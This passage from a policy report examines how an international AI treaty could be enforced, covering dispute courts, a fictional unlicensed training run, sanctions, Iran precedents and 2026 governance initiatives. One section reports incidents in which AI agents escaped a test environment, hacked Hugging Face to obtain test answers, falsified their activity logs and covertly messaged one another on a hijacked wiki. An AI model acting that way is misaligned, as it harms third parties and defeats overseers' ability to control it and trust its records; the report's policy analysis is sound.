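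Governments still use the WTO's dispute system, but less than they did. They filed 39 new disputes in 2018 and no more than ten in any year from 2020 to 2024. *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, found that panels still follow the Appellate Body's old rulings, which may explain why members still trust the panels. A ruling can also help the two sides bargain. After a panel reported in July 2026 on Turkey's restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles, Turkey and China asked the WTO to postpone adopting the report while they talk.

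The lesson for an AI treaty is that appointing judges must not require consensus. Sitting judges could stay until their successors took office, and if the council missed a deadline, an outsider such as the UN Secretary-General could fill the vacancy. These rules would stop a single state from closing the court by blocking appointments. They would not have resolved the American complaint that the judges were making law. A treaty could address that by letting a large majority of states correct the court's reading of a rule for future cases.

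### Governments as judges in aviation

Under the Chicago Convention, the ICAO Council decides disputes about civil aviation. A state that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the International Court of Justice or to arbitrators.

In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar complained to the ICAO Council that October. The four governments replied that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which ICAO had no authority to judge. In June 2018 the Council rejected this objection by secret ballot, without discussing the question or giving written reasons. The four states appealed to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2020 that the Council could hear the case, but advised it to give reasons in future. A political deal reopened the airspace in January 2021, before the Council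 had decided whether closing it was lawful.

In its ruling on jurisdiction, the court held that a dispute about aviation remains one even when it is part of a wider quarrel. An AI treaty could state the same principle, because a state accused of secret training would very likely say that the case was really about national security.

ICAO's Council decided a dispute on its merits for the first time in May 2025. The case concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 with 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought it against Russia in March 2022, under the article that forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024. The Council found that Russia had broken its duties under the convention, and the two governments asked it to order Russia to negotiate over reparations.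 Russia rejected the finding and appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025.

The MH17 case shows that a council of governments can find against a nuclear power. But the decision took more than three years, and it came after Russia had lost its seat on the Council and the support of many members. Council members are diplomats who can take instructions from their governments, so a state with more allies might have done better.

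Scher and colleagues would also make governments the judges, but with much shorter deadlines. Under their 2025 draft, a state accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they based the procedure, allows ten days for the explanation. If the accuser was not satisfied, the Executive Council would decide whether the state had violated the agreement, and could demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips. Scher and colleagues hope that states will then wait for a ruling before acting against a suspected violator. But the council would start with only the United States and China, the two states most likely to accuse each other. The draft's article on disputes also leaves out the International Court of Justice, which the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to use.

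### A court open to companies

Companies can sue an international regulator, the International Seabed Authority, at the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The chamber consists of 11 of the 21 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. The Authority gives companies contracts to explore for minerals under the high seas, and each company needs a state to sponsor it.

A company can ask the Chamber to rule that the Authority wrongly refused it a contract, broke an existing one or misused its powers, and can claim damages. The sponsoring state can take part in the case. The Chamber cannot replace the Authority's judgment with its own or strike down the Authority's general rules. These limits would fit an AI agency well. A developer could complain that the agency had ignored its test results or treated a rival more leniently, but could not ask the judges to change the boundary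 of a risk tier.

From its formation in 1997 up to 2025, the Chamber decided no contested case and gave one advisory opinion. That opinion, issued in 2011 after nine months, bears on claims for cross-border harm. The judges concluded that a sponsoring state must take reasonable steps to make the company it sponsors follow the rules, but does not have to pay for every accident. If the state has done its duty and the company is bankrupt, the victim may get nothing, so the judges suggested a trust fund. Licensed AI developers could pay into a similar fund.

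Companies can also avoid the Authority. The United States never joined the law of the sea convention, and in April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the US government for permission to mine the international seabed. An AI developer that disliked the agency's decisions could similarly move to a state outside the treaty, as long as it could get chips there.

### The International Court of Justice and consent

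The International Court of Justice in The Hague has 15 judges and hears disputes between states about any part of international law. It can hear a case only if both states consent, which they can do for a single dispute, through a treaty clause, or by a general declaration. About 75 states have such declarations in force, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it for supporting armed rebels.

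A clause in the AI treaty could give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over future disputes, so governments would not have to create a new court. But if the treaty let states opt out of the clause, the leading AI states probably would. The United States and China both rejected the court's automatic jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention.

The court also cannot hear a case in which a company or an international organisation is a party, so a state that disputed the agency's finding could not sue the agency there. Some of the UN's own agreements get round this by letting one side ask the court for an advisory opinion. Both sides promise beforehand to accept the opinion, which is not normally binding. An AI treaty could do the same for disputes between states and the agency, if the UN General Assembly authorised the agency to ask for opinions. Disputes over licences and claims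 by individual victims would still need another court.

### Four objections to an AI court

Courts are slow compared with AI training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100 chips, so a developer could finish nine in the nine months that a WTO panel has to report. Courts usually deal with delay by issuing interim orders, which tell the parties what to do until the final judgment. In March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine sued, the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its invasion, but Russia ignored the order. In an AI case, the adjudicator could order a developer to switch off the disputed chips, and inspectors could at least check whether it had complied.

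Mistakenly ordering chips to be shut down would be expensive. If chips rent for $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle for 30 days wastes $144 million. Rivals might bring false complaints just to cause that loss. The treaty could require strong initial evidence before any order, let the chips do other work under supervision, and make an accuser pay if it acted in bad faith.

Judges may not understand the technology. The International Court of Justice can appoint expert assessors, who sit with the judges but do not vote, though it has hardly used this power. India and Pakistan went further in their 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers, which sends technical differences to a neutral engineer and legal disputes to a court of arbitration. In 2007 a Swiss engineer accepted most of India's design for the Baglihar dam and ordered some changes. An AI treaty could let a computer scientist decide how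 much compute a run had used, and let judges decide whether that broke the treaty. But the parties may disagree about which questions are technical, as India and Pakistan have over later dams.

The best evidence may be secret. It could come from a spy in a foreign laboratory, or include details of a model that competitors would want. In the WTO's long dispute over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, a small number of approved people read the most sensitive business documents under strict security. British courts go further in some security cases by excluding the accused and their lawyers from part of the hearing, where a lawyer with security clearance represents the accused instead. But that lawyer generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the accused, who may be the only person able to explain it.

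A treaty could reduce the need for secret hearings by letting inspectors use intelligence only to decide where to look. If a spy's report led them to a hidden data centre, the adjudicator could judge the case on the chips and records they found there. This would not help if the site was empty by the time they arrived.

The most serious objection is that major powers will refuse to accept a court's authority, especially over security. In December 2022 a WTO panel rejected the American argument that national security justified tariffs on steel. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to judge such questions, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members. That same month China complained to the WTO about American export controls on advanced chips, and the United States gave a similar answer. China also refused to take part when the Philippines sued it over the South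 China Sea, and rejected the tribunal's ruling in 2016.

A ruling can be useful even when a state refuses to take part in the case. In 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship under the Dutch flag, and boycotted the case that the Netherlands brought. The law of the sea tribunal ordered the release of the ship and its crew. Russia soon freed the crew under an amnesty, returned the ship the following year, and paid €2.7 million in a settlement in 2019, though it never accepted that the tribunal had jurisdiction. But Russia gave up little by releasing a ship and 30 people to improve relations, and a leading AI model would be worth far more to the state that held it.

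Governments that reject a binding court might accept a reviewer who only recommends. Since 2009, people on the UN's list of al-Qaeda suspects have been able to appeal to an independent ombudsperson, who studies the evidence and advises the Security Council's sanctions committee. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's advice to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Security Council. The United States, Russia and China accepted this procedure, and dozens of people have left the list through it.

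An AI treaty could start with a similar reviewer for the agency's findings and licences. The reviewer would publish as much of its reasoning as secrecy allowed, and the agency would have to follow the advice or explain publicly why it had not. This would protect companies and smaller states from careless decisions by the agency. The reviewer would help less in a dispute between the United States and China, because neither has much to fear from advice.

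## From a suspected violation to a sanction

An accusation that a state had broken the safety protocol could involve all four bodies in turn. Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave the procedure to later work, so the steps in the example below are invented, as are most of the deadlines.

### An unlicensed training run

Suppose the protocol requires a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP. A company in Arvenia, a fictional member state, has 100,000 H100 chips in a declared data centre and says it uses them to answer customers' questions. It secretly starts a training run that will use 10^26 FLOP and take about 29 days. The run passes the licence threshold by the end of the third day.

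The agency becomes suspicious on day 5 because the data centre's power use is constant, though customer demand usually falls at night, and little data leaves the building. The agency asks Arvenia's government for an explanation, which is due within five days, as in the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues. The government may know nothing about the run. It will probably ask the company, which then has several days to falsify its records. On day 10 the government replies that the company is working through a backlog of customers' documents. That could be true, so the agency needs to inspect.

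Inspectors enter on day 11 and spend three days on site. They look at how the operator has connected the chips, compare its records with the electricity meters and re-run samples of the reported work. The results do not match those reported. Arvenia could have refused entry by citing trade secrets or national security. The treaty should make refusal a breach in itself, because otherwise a guilty state's best defence would be to refuse inspection.

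The agency then asks the commission whether the chips were training a single model above the threshold, and how dangerous that model could be. Scientists could answer the first question in about three days from the inspectors' records. The second is much harder, because a half-trained model may lack abilities it would gain later in training. The commission could give only a rough estimate based on compute, and Arvenia would quote any scientist who disagreed.

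On day 17 Arvenia challenges the findings before the adjudicator. It now admits that the company was training models, but says there were several small ones, each below the threshold. The adjudicator hears both sides and rules in ten days, which is fast given that the International Court of Justice took 18 days to issue only an interim order on Ukraine. Arvenia could also boycott the case, or it could ask for time to hire its own experts, a request that a fair court would find hard to refuse.

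The adjudicator finds a breach and recommends that members stop selling chips to Arvenia. The council meets three days later. Arvenia's allies may try to block or weaken the penalty. Even if they fail, member states still have to make their own companies obey.

| Step | Who acts | Ends on | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agency | Day 5 | 17% |
| Clarification | Arvenia's government | Day 10 | 35% |
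| Inspection | Agency | Day 14 | 48% |
| Technical opinion | Commission | Day 17 | 59% |
| Challenge | Adjudicator | Day 27 | 93% |
| Decision | Council | Day 30 | 100% |

Even with these unrealistically short deadlines, the company finishes its model a day before the council decides. With 100,000 of the newer B200 chips, it would finish on about day 13, while the inspectors were still on site. A penalty might still deter other states, but the company would have the model and could copy it.

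### Iran's two cases

Nuclear enforcement has taken years. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran, and IAEA inspectors first visited the enrichment plant at Natanz in February 2003. The IAEA's Board of Governors did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. It reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. In the more than four years between the disclosure and the sanctions, Arvenia's data centre could have completed about 55 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, one after another.

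Much of that delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. Iran agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment. The suspension was incomplete and had collapsed by early 2006, but for part of that time it slowed the enrichment work under negotiation. Talks with Arvenia would be much less useful if it kept running the chips during them.

The Board found Iran non-compliant for a second time on 12 June 2025, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

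| Step | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Board finds non-compliance | September 2005 | June 2025 |
| Board reports Iran to the Security Council | February 2006 | September 2026 |
| Security Council responds | First sanctions, December 2006 | Russia and China veto experts to monitor sanctions, September 2026 |

The second report took 15 months, compared with less than five in the first case. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

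Meanwhile the inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks, Iran had enough for ten weapons if enriched further, by an IAEA yardstick. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that by 19 November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

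Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman as saying that the alleged non-compliance stems from the attacks. The attacks may explain why Iran refuses access now, but they don't explain the June 2025 finding, which came before them and concerned much older traces. Iran's complaint still matters for an AI treaty, because a government that expects an attack on its declared sites has a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

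Scher and colleagues would allow states to disrupt the development of superintelligence if other pressure failed. A finding of non-compliance could then become a pretext for force. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and under the agreement they exchange lists of the sites every year. As a partial remedy, an AI treaty could similarly protect any declared data centre that remained open to inspectors.

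### Emergency powers

The agency would need the power to stop a suspicious run before anyone had proved a violation. Its head could order Arvenia to have the chips switched off within 24 hours and to preserve the records and the partly trained model. If the order came on day 5, the run would stop on day 6 with 21 percent of the work done. Inspectors would also have to seal the saved copies of the model, because the company could otherwise resume the run somewhere else.

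Arvenia could ignore the order, and the agency would have no police to enforce it. But disobedience would be much easier to prove than an unlicensed training run, since inspectors would only have to show that the chips were still running. The council could impose a temporary penalty just for disobeying the order while the main case continued.

False alarms would be a serious problem. If the agency monitored 1,000 data centres and its automatic check wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each month, there would be 120 false alarms a year. With one real violation a year, more than 99 percent of the alarms would concern innocent operators. Requiring a second sign of cheating, with the same error rate, would cut the false alarms to about one a year if the two kinds of error were independent. But they would often coincide, because an unusual but lawful job could change both power use and network traffic.

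Governments could also abuse the power. A state might pass on misleading intelligence just before a foreign competitor launched a model, or press the head of the agency to leave an ally alone. Several limits would make abuse harder:

- A judge on call would have to approve each order within 48 hours.
- The order would lapse after seven days unless the adjudicator extended it, and after 30 days unless the council did.
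- Nobody could copy the model or use it while the order was in force.
- The agency would publish its reasons afterwards and compensate the operator if it had acted carelessly.

These limits would let a guilty state escape if the agency could not collect evidence in time. That is a real drawback, but an agency that could close any data centre indefinitely on suspicion would itself be dangerous, and few governments would accept it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue for preparing rules early because governments might otherwise respond badly to a sudden AI crisis. Their argument applies especially to emergency powers, since governments would struggle to agree on limits during a crisis.

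### Choosing a sanction

The mildest penalty would be to suspend Arvenia's vote and its access to the benefits of membership, such as research from the joint laboratory. In a discouraging precedent, the IAEA's Board suspended most technical aid to North Korea in June 1994, and North Korea announced three days later that it was leaving the agency. An AI treaty should therefore keep a suspended state's duties in force, including the duty to accept inspections. Suspension would probably worry a state that depended on shared technology, but not one that expected a large military advantage from a secret model.

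Banning chip sales to Arvenia would hurt it more, and only a few supplier countries would need to take part. Scher and colleagues would add export controls on chipmaking equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans. But Arvenia would keep the chips it had, and could use them to train more capable models each year as methods improved. The sales ban would therefore work best if the council also ordered Arvenia to shut down its existing chips or hand them over.

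The Montreal Protocol used its trade restrictions on outsiders mainly to get countries to join. Its parties later extended the import ban on the listed chemicals to products that contained them, such as refrigerators. An outsider could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits. Every UN member state eventually joined; money for developing countries and cheaper substitutes also helped. An AI treaty could include a similar exception, so that a state that stayed outside the treaty but followed its safety rules could still buy chips. That state would have to accept inspections so that others could check its compliance.

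The ozone treaty has a gentler procedure for members that miss their targets. Another member, the treaty's secretariat or the member itself can raise the problem with a committee of ten governments, which tries to agree on a plan for returning to compliance. The meeting of all members makes any formal decision. It can offer technical and financial help, issue a caution, or suspend rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in ozone-depleting chemicals.

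Russia went through this procedure in 1995, when it admitted that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and made international aid depend on progress. Russia objected to the restrictions, but it ended CFC production in 2000, with help from foreign donors to pay for closing the factories.

Help worked for Russia because its main problem was a lack of money. It would also suit a country whose AI regulator had too few qualified staff, but it would be a poor response to the violation by Arvenia's company, which broke the rules on purpose. The treaty could offer help to states that reported their own failures and keep penalties for those that hid them, which would give governments a reason to report problems early. The agency would have to set a deadline so that a cheating state could not spend years discussing a compliance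 plan.

Security Council sanctions can bind every UN member, including states outside the AI treaty, but any of the five permanent members can veto them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a way around the veto, called snapback. If a participant reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but it could not veto the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and by their account the sanctions returned that September.

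Russia and China never accepted this. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* quotes the Russian delegation's argument that the Council had finished with the issue when its resolution on the deal expired in October 2025. Snapback had formally restored the sanctions, but it did not protect the mandate of the experts monitoring them. An AI treaty with automatic sanctions should also give its inspectors a permanent mandate and budget.

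Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has had to debate each Security Council veto within ten working days, which puts a little political pressure on the government that cast it. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes the debate on 1 October, in which China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and on the attacks on Iran. The Assembly can make a government explain its veto but cannot override it. If Arvenia had a permanent member as an ally, the AI council would have to rely on its own members to cut off chips and trade. If the violator were the United States or China, it might lose little from these measures.

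### An accident at OpenAI

A developer can also cause harm without trying to break any rule. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents had done this, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. The agents had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken in to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, but nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

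No law clearly required OpenAI to tell the authorities. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way. As Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the event also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the incident met this test. A California emergency official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

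European law is broader but may not have applied either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice that OpenAI signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that these duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that European officials said OpenAI had told them about the incident before telling the public. Anthropic had also informed them before disclosing that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests.

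The European Commission could not have forced OpenAI to cooperate when OpenAI made its disclosure, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers 12 days later, on 2 August. These powers let it demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

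OpenAI largely decided what outsiders could investigate. It let researchers from METR and Redwood Research study 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. They still found, among other things, that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. California's attorney general later announced an investigation, but members of the US Congress had little success getting key records.

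The CIGI design would not automatically have done better, because it contains no explicit duty to report accidents. The agency could make reporting a condition of a licence. OpenAI would then have reported the incident to an American regulator, which would have told the agency. The American regulator would have led the investigation, with agency inspectors present if the treaty allowed it. The commission would have studied whether similar agents elsewhere might do the same, and might have raised its rating for that type of system. The council would have had nothing to decide unless new limits were needed. A claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI would normally have gone to an American court rather than the adjudicator.

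The reporting duty should apply whenever a model escapes its test environment, even if nobody can show damage, and it should cover unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena argue that current laws require proof of danger before a report, although the purpose of a report is to find out how dangerous an event was. They suggest a short notice first and a detailed report later, so that staff can concentrate on containing the problem. If the escape is still under way, the first notice should come within hours, because an attacked company in another country might otherwise mistake the agents for a foreign government's hackers.

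Companies may hide accidents if every report leads to a penalty. Aviation has dealt with this by separating safety investigations from decisions about blame. Under ICAO's rules, an accident investigation aims only to prevent further accidents, and courts deal with liability. An AI treaty could do the same, and could also punish late or false reports more severely than the accident itself. It should not promise immunity, however, because a company that ignored warnings for weeks could then escape punishment by reporting the accident.

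A reporting duty also fails if the developer doesn't notice the violation. In another incident that year, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages to one another over two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed it in September and later filed a report with the European Commission. The agency would therefore need to accept reports directly from victims and independent researchers, and have the right to question developers about them.

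## Which existing bodies could take on these functions

Cass-Beggs and colleagues allow that each of their four proposed bodies could develop from an existing one, and several candidates were already working on AI in 2026. An adapted body would start with staff, a budget and members, but also with its old rules and its members' old disputes.

### Five tests for a candidate

A body needs a legal mandate for the new work, and some existing mandates are much broader than others. The ICAO Council adopted its first security standards in 1974, after a wave of aircraft hijackings, without amending the Chicago Convention, because the convention's aim of safe aviation was broad enough to cover them. The IAEA's Statute is about atomic energy, so inspecting AI data centres would probably require an amendment, which two thirds of the members must accept. Members have been trying to complete a much smaller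 amendment, on Board seats, since 1999.

A body can't supervise developers in the main AI states unless those states are members, but it may be unable to act if each of them has a veto. A lack of expertise is easier to fix than missing members, since a body can hire people or borrow them from national institutes, though few people can test frontier models.

A body must also be able to act before a model is obsolete, and it needs access to companies. Access is the hardest requirement for most UN bodies to meet, because they deal with governments and have no right to enter a company's offices or see an unreleased model.

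The table applies these tests to ten candidates. The text below describes two of them, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in more detail.

| Function | Candidate | Mandate | Members | Expertise in AI | Speed | Access to companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | UN Security Council | Can bind all states on threats to peace | 15 states, five with vetoes | Little of its own | Days, if no permanent member objects | By invitation |
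| Council | Global Dialogue | Discussion of non-military AI | All UN members | Reports from the UN Scientific Panel | One session a year | Companies may attend |
| Council | G20 | None in law | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Borrowed from other bodies | One summit a year | Through members |
| Commission | UN Scientific Panel | Reviews existing research | 40 experts | Strong | About two months for its first brief | No right of access |
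| Commission | Network of government institutes | Voluntary joint testing | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Strong | Months | By agreement with developers |
| Agency | IAEA | Nuclear energy | About 180 states | Inspection skills, but not for AI | Decades to amend its Statute | None for AI |
| Agency | International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Telecommunications | 194 states | Some, in technical standards | Months to years for a standard | Many companies take part |
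| Agency | WAICO | AI cooperation and access | At least 34 states, without the United States | Not yet shown | Less than a year from proposal to signing | Through members |
| Adjudicator | International Court of Justice | Disputes that states agree to bring | All UN members | Law only | Usually years | Companies cannot be parties |
| Adjudicator | Permanent Court of Arbitration | Disputes that the parties agree to bring | States, organisations and companies can be parties | Parties can choose expert arbitrators | Months to years | Companies can be parties |

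The commission would be the easiest of the four to build from existing bodies. The UN Scientific Panel has legitimacy, and the government institutes already test models before release. A new mandate could let the institutes supply test results to a rating committee drawn partly from the Panel, provided China joined the testing.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration, founded in The Hague in 1899, could handle adjudication without a new building or permanent judges. It helps the parties to a dispute set up a tribunal for that case. In 2011 it adopted rules for disputes about outer space. Both states and companies can use them, and they provide for a list of technical experts. Similar rules for AI would cover disputes over licences, which the International Court of Justice cannot hear. But arbitrators in different cases may interpret the same treaty differently, and no appeal court would settle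 the matter.

No existing body comes close to filling the role of the standards agency. The ITU has companies among its members and long experience of writing standards, but it has no inspectors, and governments and firms are free to ignore most of its standards. The IAEA has inspectors, but it has no mandate over AI.

The Security Council is the only candidate that can impose duties on every state, and it can act quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required all countries to criminalise the financing of terrorism. It could in principle require them to license frontier AI developers. It held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI is the Council's business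 because it makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to get.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for safeguards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted states to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. But the Council could not adopt any of this over a permanent member's objection, and the United States objected at the meeting.

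### The Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same August 2025 resolution as the Scientific Panel. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in 2027. At its sessions, governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss cooperation and exchange experience. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion.

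The Dialogue, as it stands, could not act as the council in the CIGI design, although it has the widest membership of any AI forum and receives the Panel's reports. It has no vote to set a risk limit, no treaty to make such a limit binding, and no role in military AI. It also meets too rarely to respond to an incident. At its launch in New York, China's deputy foreign minister accurately described the Dialogue and the Panel as platforms for communication, consensus building and cooperation (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

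The Dialogue would be more useful as a substitute for a Conference of the Parties until a treaty exists. The resolution asks the co-chairs of the 2027 session to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. A government that wanted a framework convention could use those consultations to find out which principles most states would accept. The General Assembly could also widen the Dialogue's terms with another resolution. That would be much easier than amending a treaty, but the Assembly's resolutions would not bind anyone.

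### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025. Governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the 29 founding members, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony.

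Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total membership to at least 34.

Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It can therefore work with the UN without answering to it. The RCC, which coordinates communications policy among former Soviet states, lists WAICO's objectives in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as widening cooperation, improving access to AI technology and services, and promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI.

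These objectives suit an organisation that helps its members obtain and use AI. Governments could pursue all of them without licensing a developer or inspecting a data centre. This probably made the agreement easier to sign, because a government that joined gained access to technology and gave up little. Many of the countries that the UN Panel found missing from discussions of AI governance would value that access more than a safety inspectorate that mostly visits the United States and China.

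WAICO would be a poor choice as the global agency. The United States and its allies would be unlikely to let an organisation based in Shanghai, with Russia and Iran among its members, examine their companies' models. China would be just as unlikely to let an agency in Washington examine its companies' models. WAICO could still help with standards. The network of government institutes has no Chinese member, so the two groups could test the same open-weight models separately and compare their results without revealing anything secret.

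### The September Call

Norway and Finland led the broadest request for a new institution, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which was published on 21 September 2026. Its 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries had signed by the next day, when the Dutch government published the text. Other leaders can still sign.

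The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

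In the CIGI design, the agency sets standards and verifies compliance, and convening states is a small part of the council's work. The leaders did not mention a court, and they did not say who would choose the thresholds or what states would do after they met. The text of the Call is more cautious than some press accounts, which described it as a demand for binding international oversight. It refers to exploring an institution, which a government can do for years without agreeing to one.

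### Singapore, Paris and Bridgetown

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came closer to the CIGI design in a speech to the General Assembly on 26 September. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he urged governments to explore options including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also said the world might need an institution to do for AI some of what the ITU and the IAEA do in their fields, particularly setting common technical standards.

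Balakrishnan thought it was too late to halt AI development because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. He wanted limits on what autonomous systems can do, tests before deployment and ways to intervene when systems misbehave. He also insisted that states without advanced models must have a real say. Turkey's president made a similar call for a common legal framework at the same Assembly.

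However, the IAEA conducts inspections, while a government can follow ITU standards without admitting inspectors. The choice between these models would determine whether a new institution could catch a state that cheated, and Singapore left that choice open.

A narrower document followed on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign.

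The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with the network of government institutes helping to make results comparable. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and keep them in a shared public repository. The developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which covers unreleased systems like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

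The Paris signatories went less far on institutions than the leaders did in September. They would strengthen existing channels for reporting incidents and explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration is voluntary, and developers are to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". But Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed the Call by late September, signed in Paris. Governments may find it easier to agree on testing and reporting than on a new organisation.

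Later in November, at the AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree on an international framework within a year. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press for it. Britain will have another opportunity when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that his government would put AI at the centre of the group's discussions and seek a single set of global safety standards.

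The G20 has no treaty or inspectors, but it has strengthened an existing body before. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, its leaders converted the Financial Stability Forum, a group of rich countries' financial regulators, into the Financial Stability Board and admitted all the G20 members. The Board has no legal power over its members, but it publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. A similar board for AI could name the developers that need the strictest supervision and leave national regulators to supervise them. It would depend on those regulators having the necessary powers, which American regulators mostly lacked in 2026.

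### The American refusal and the Chinese offer

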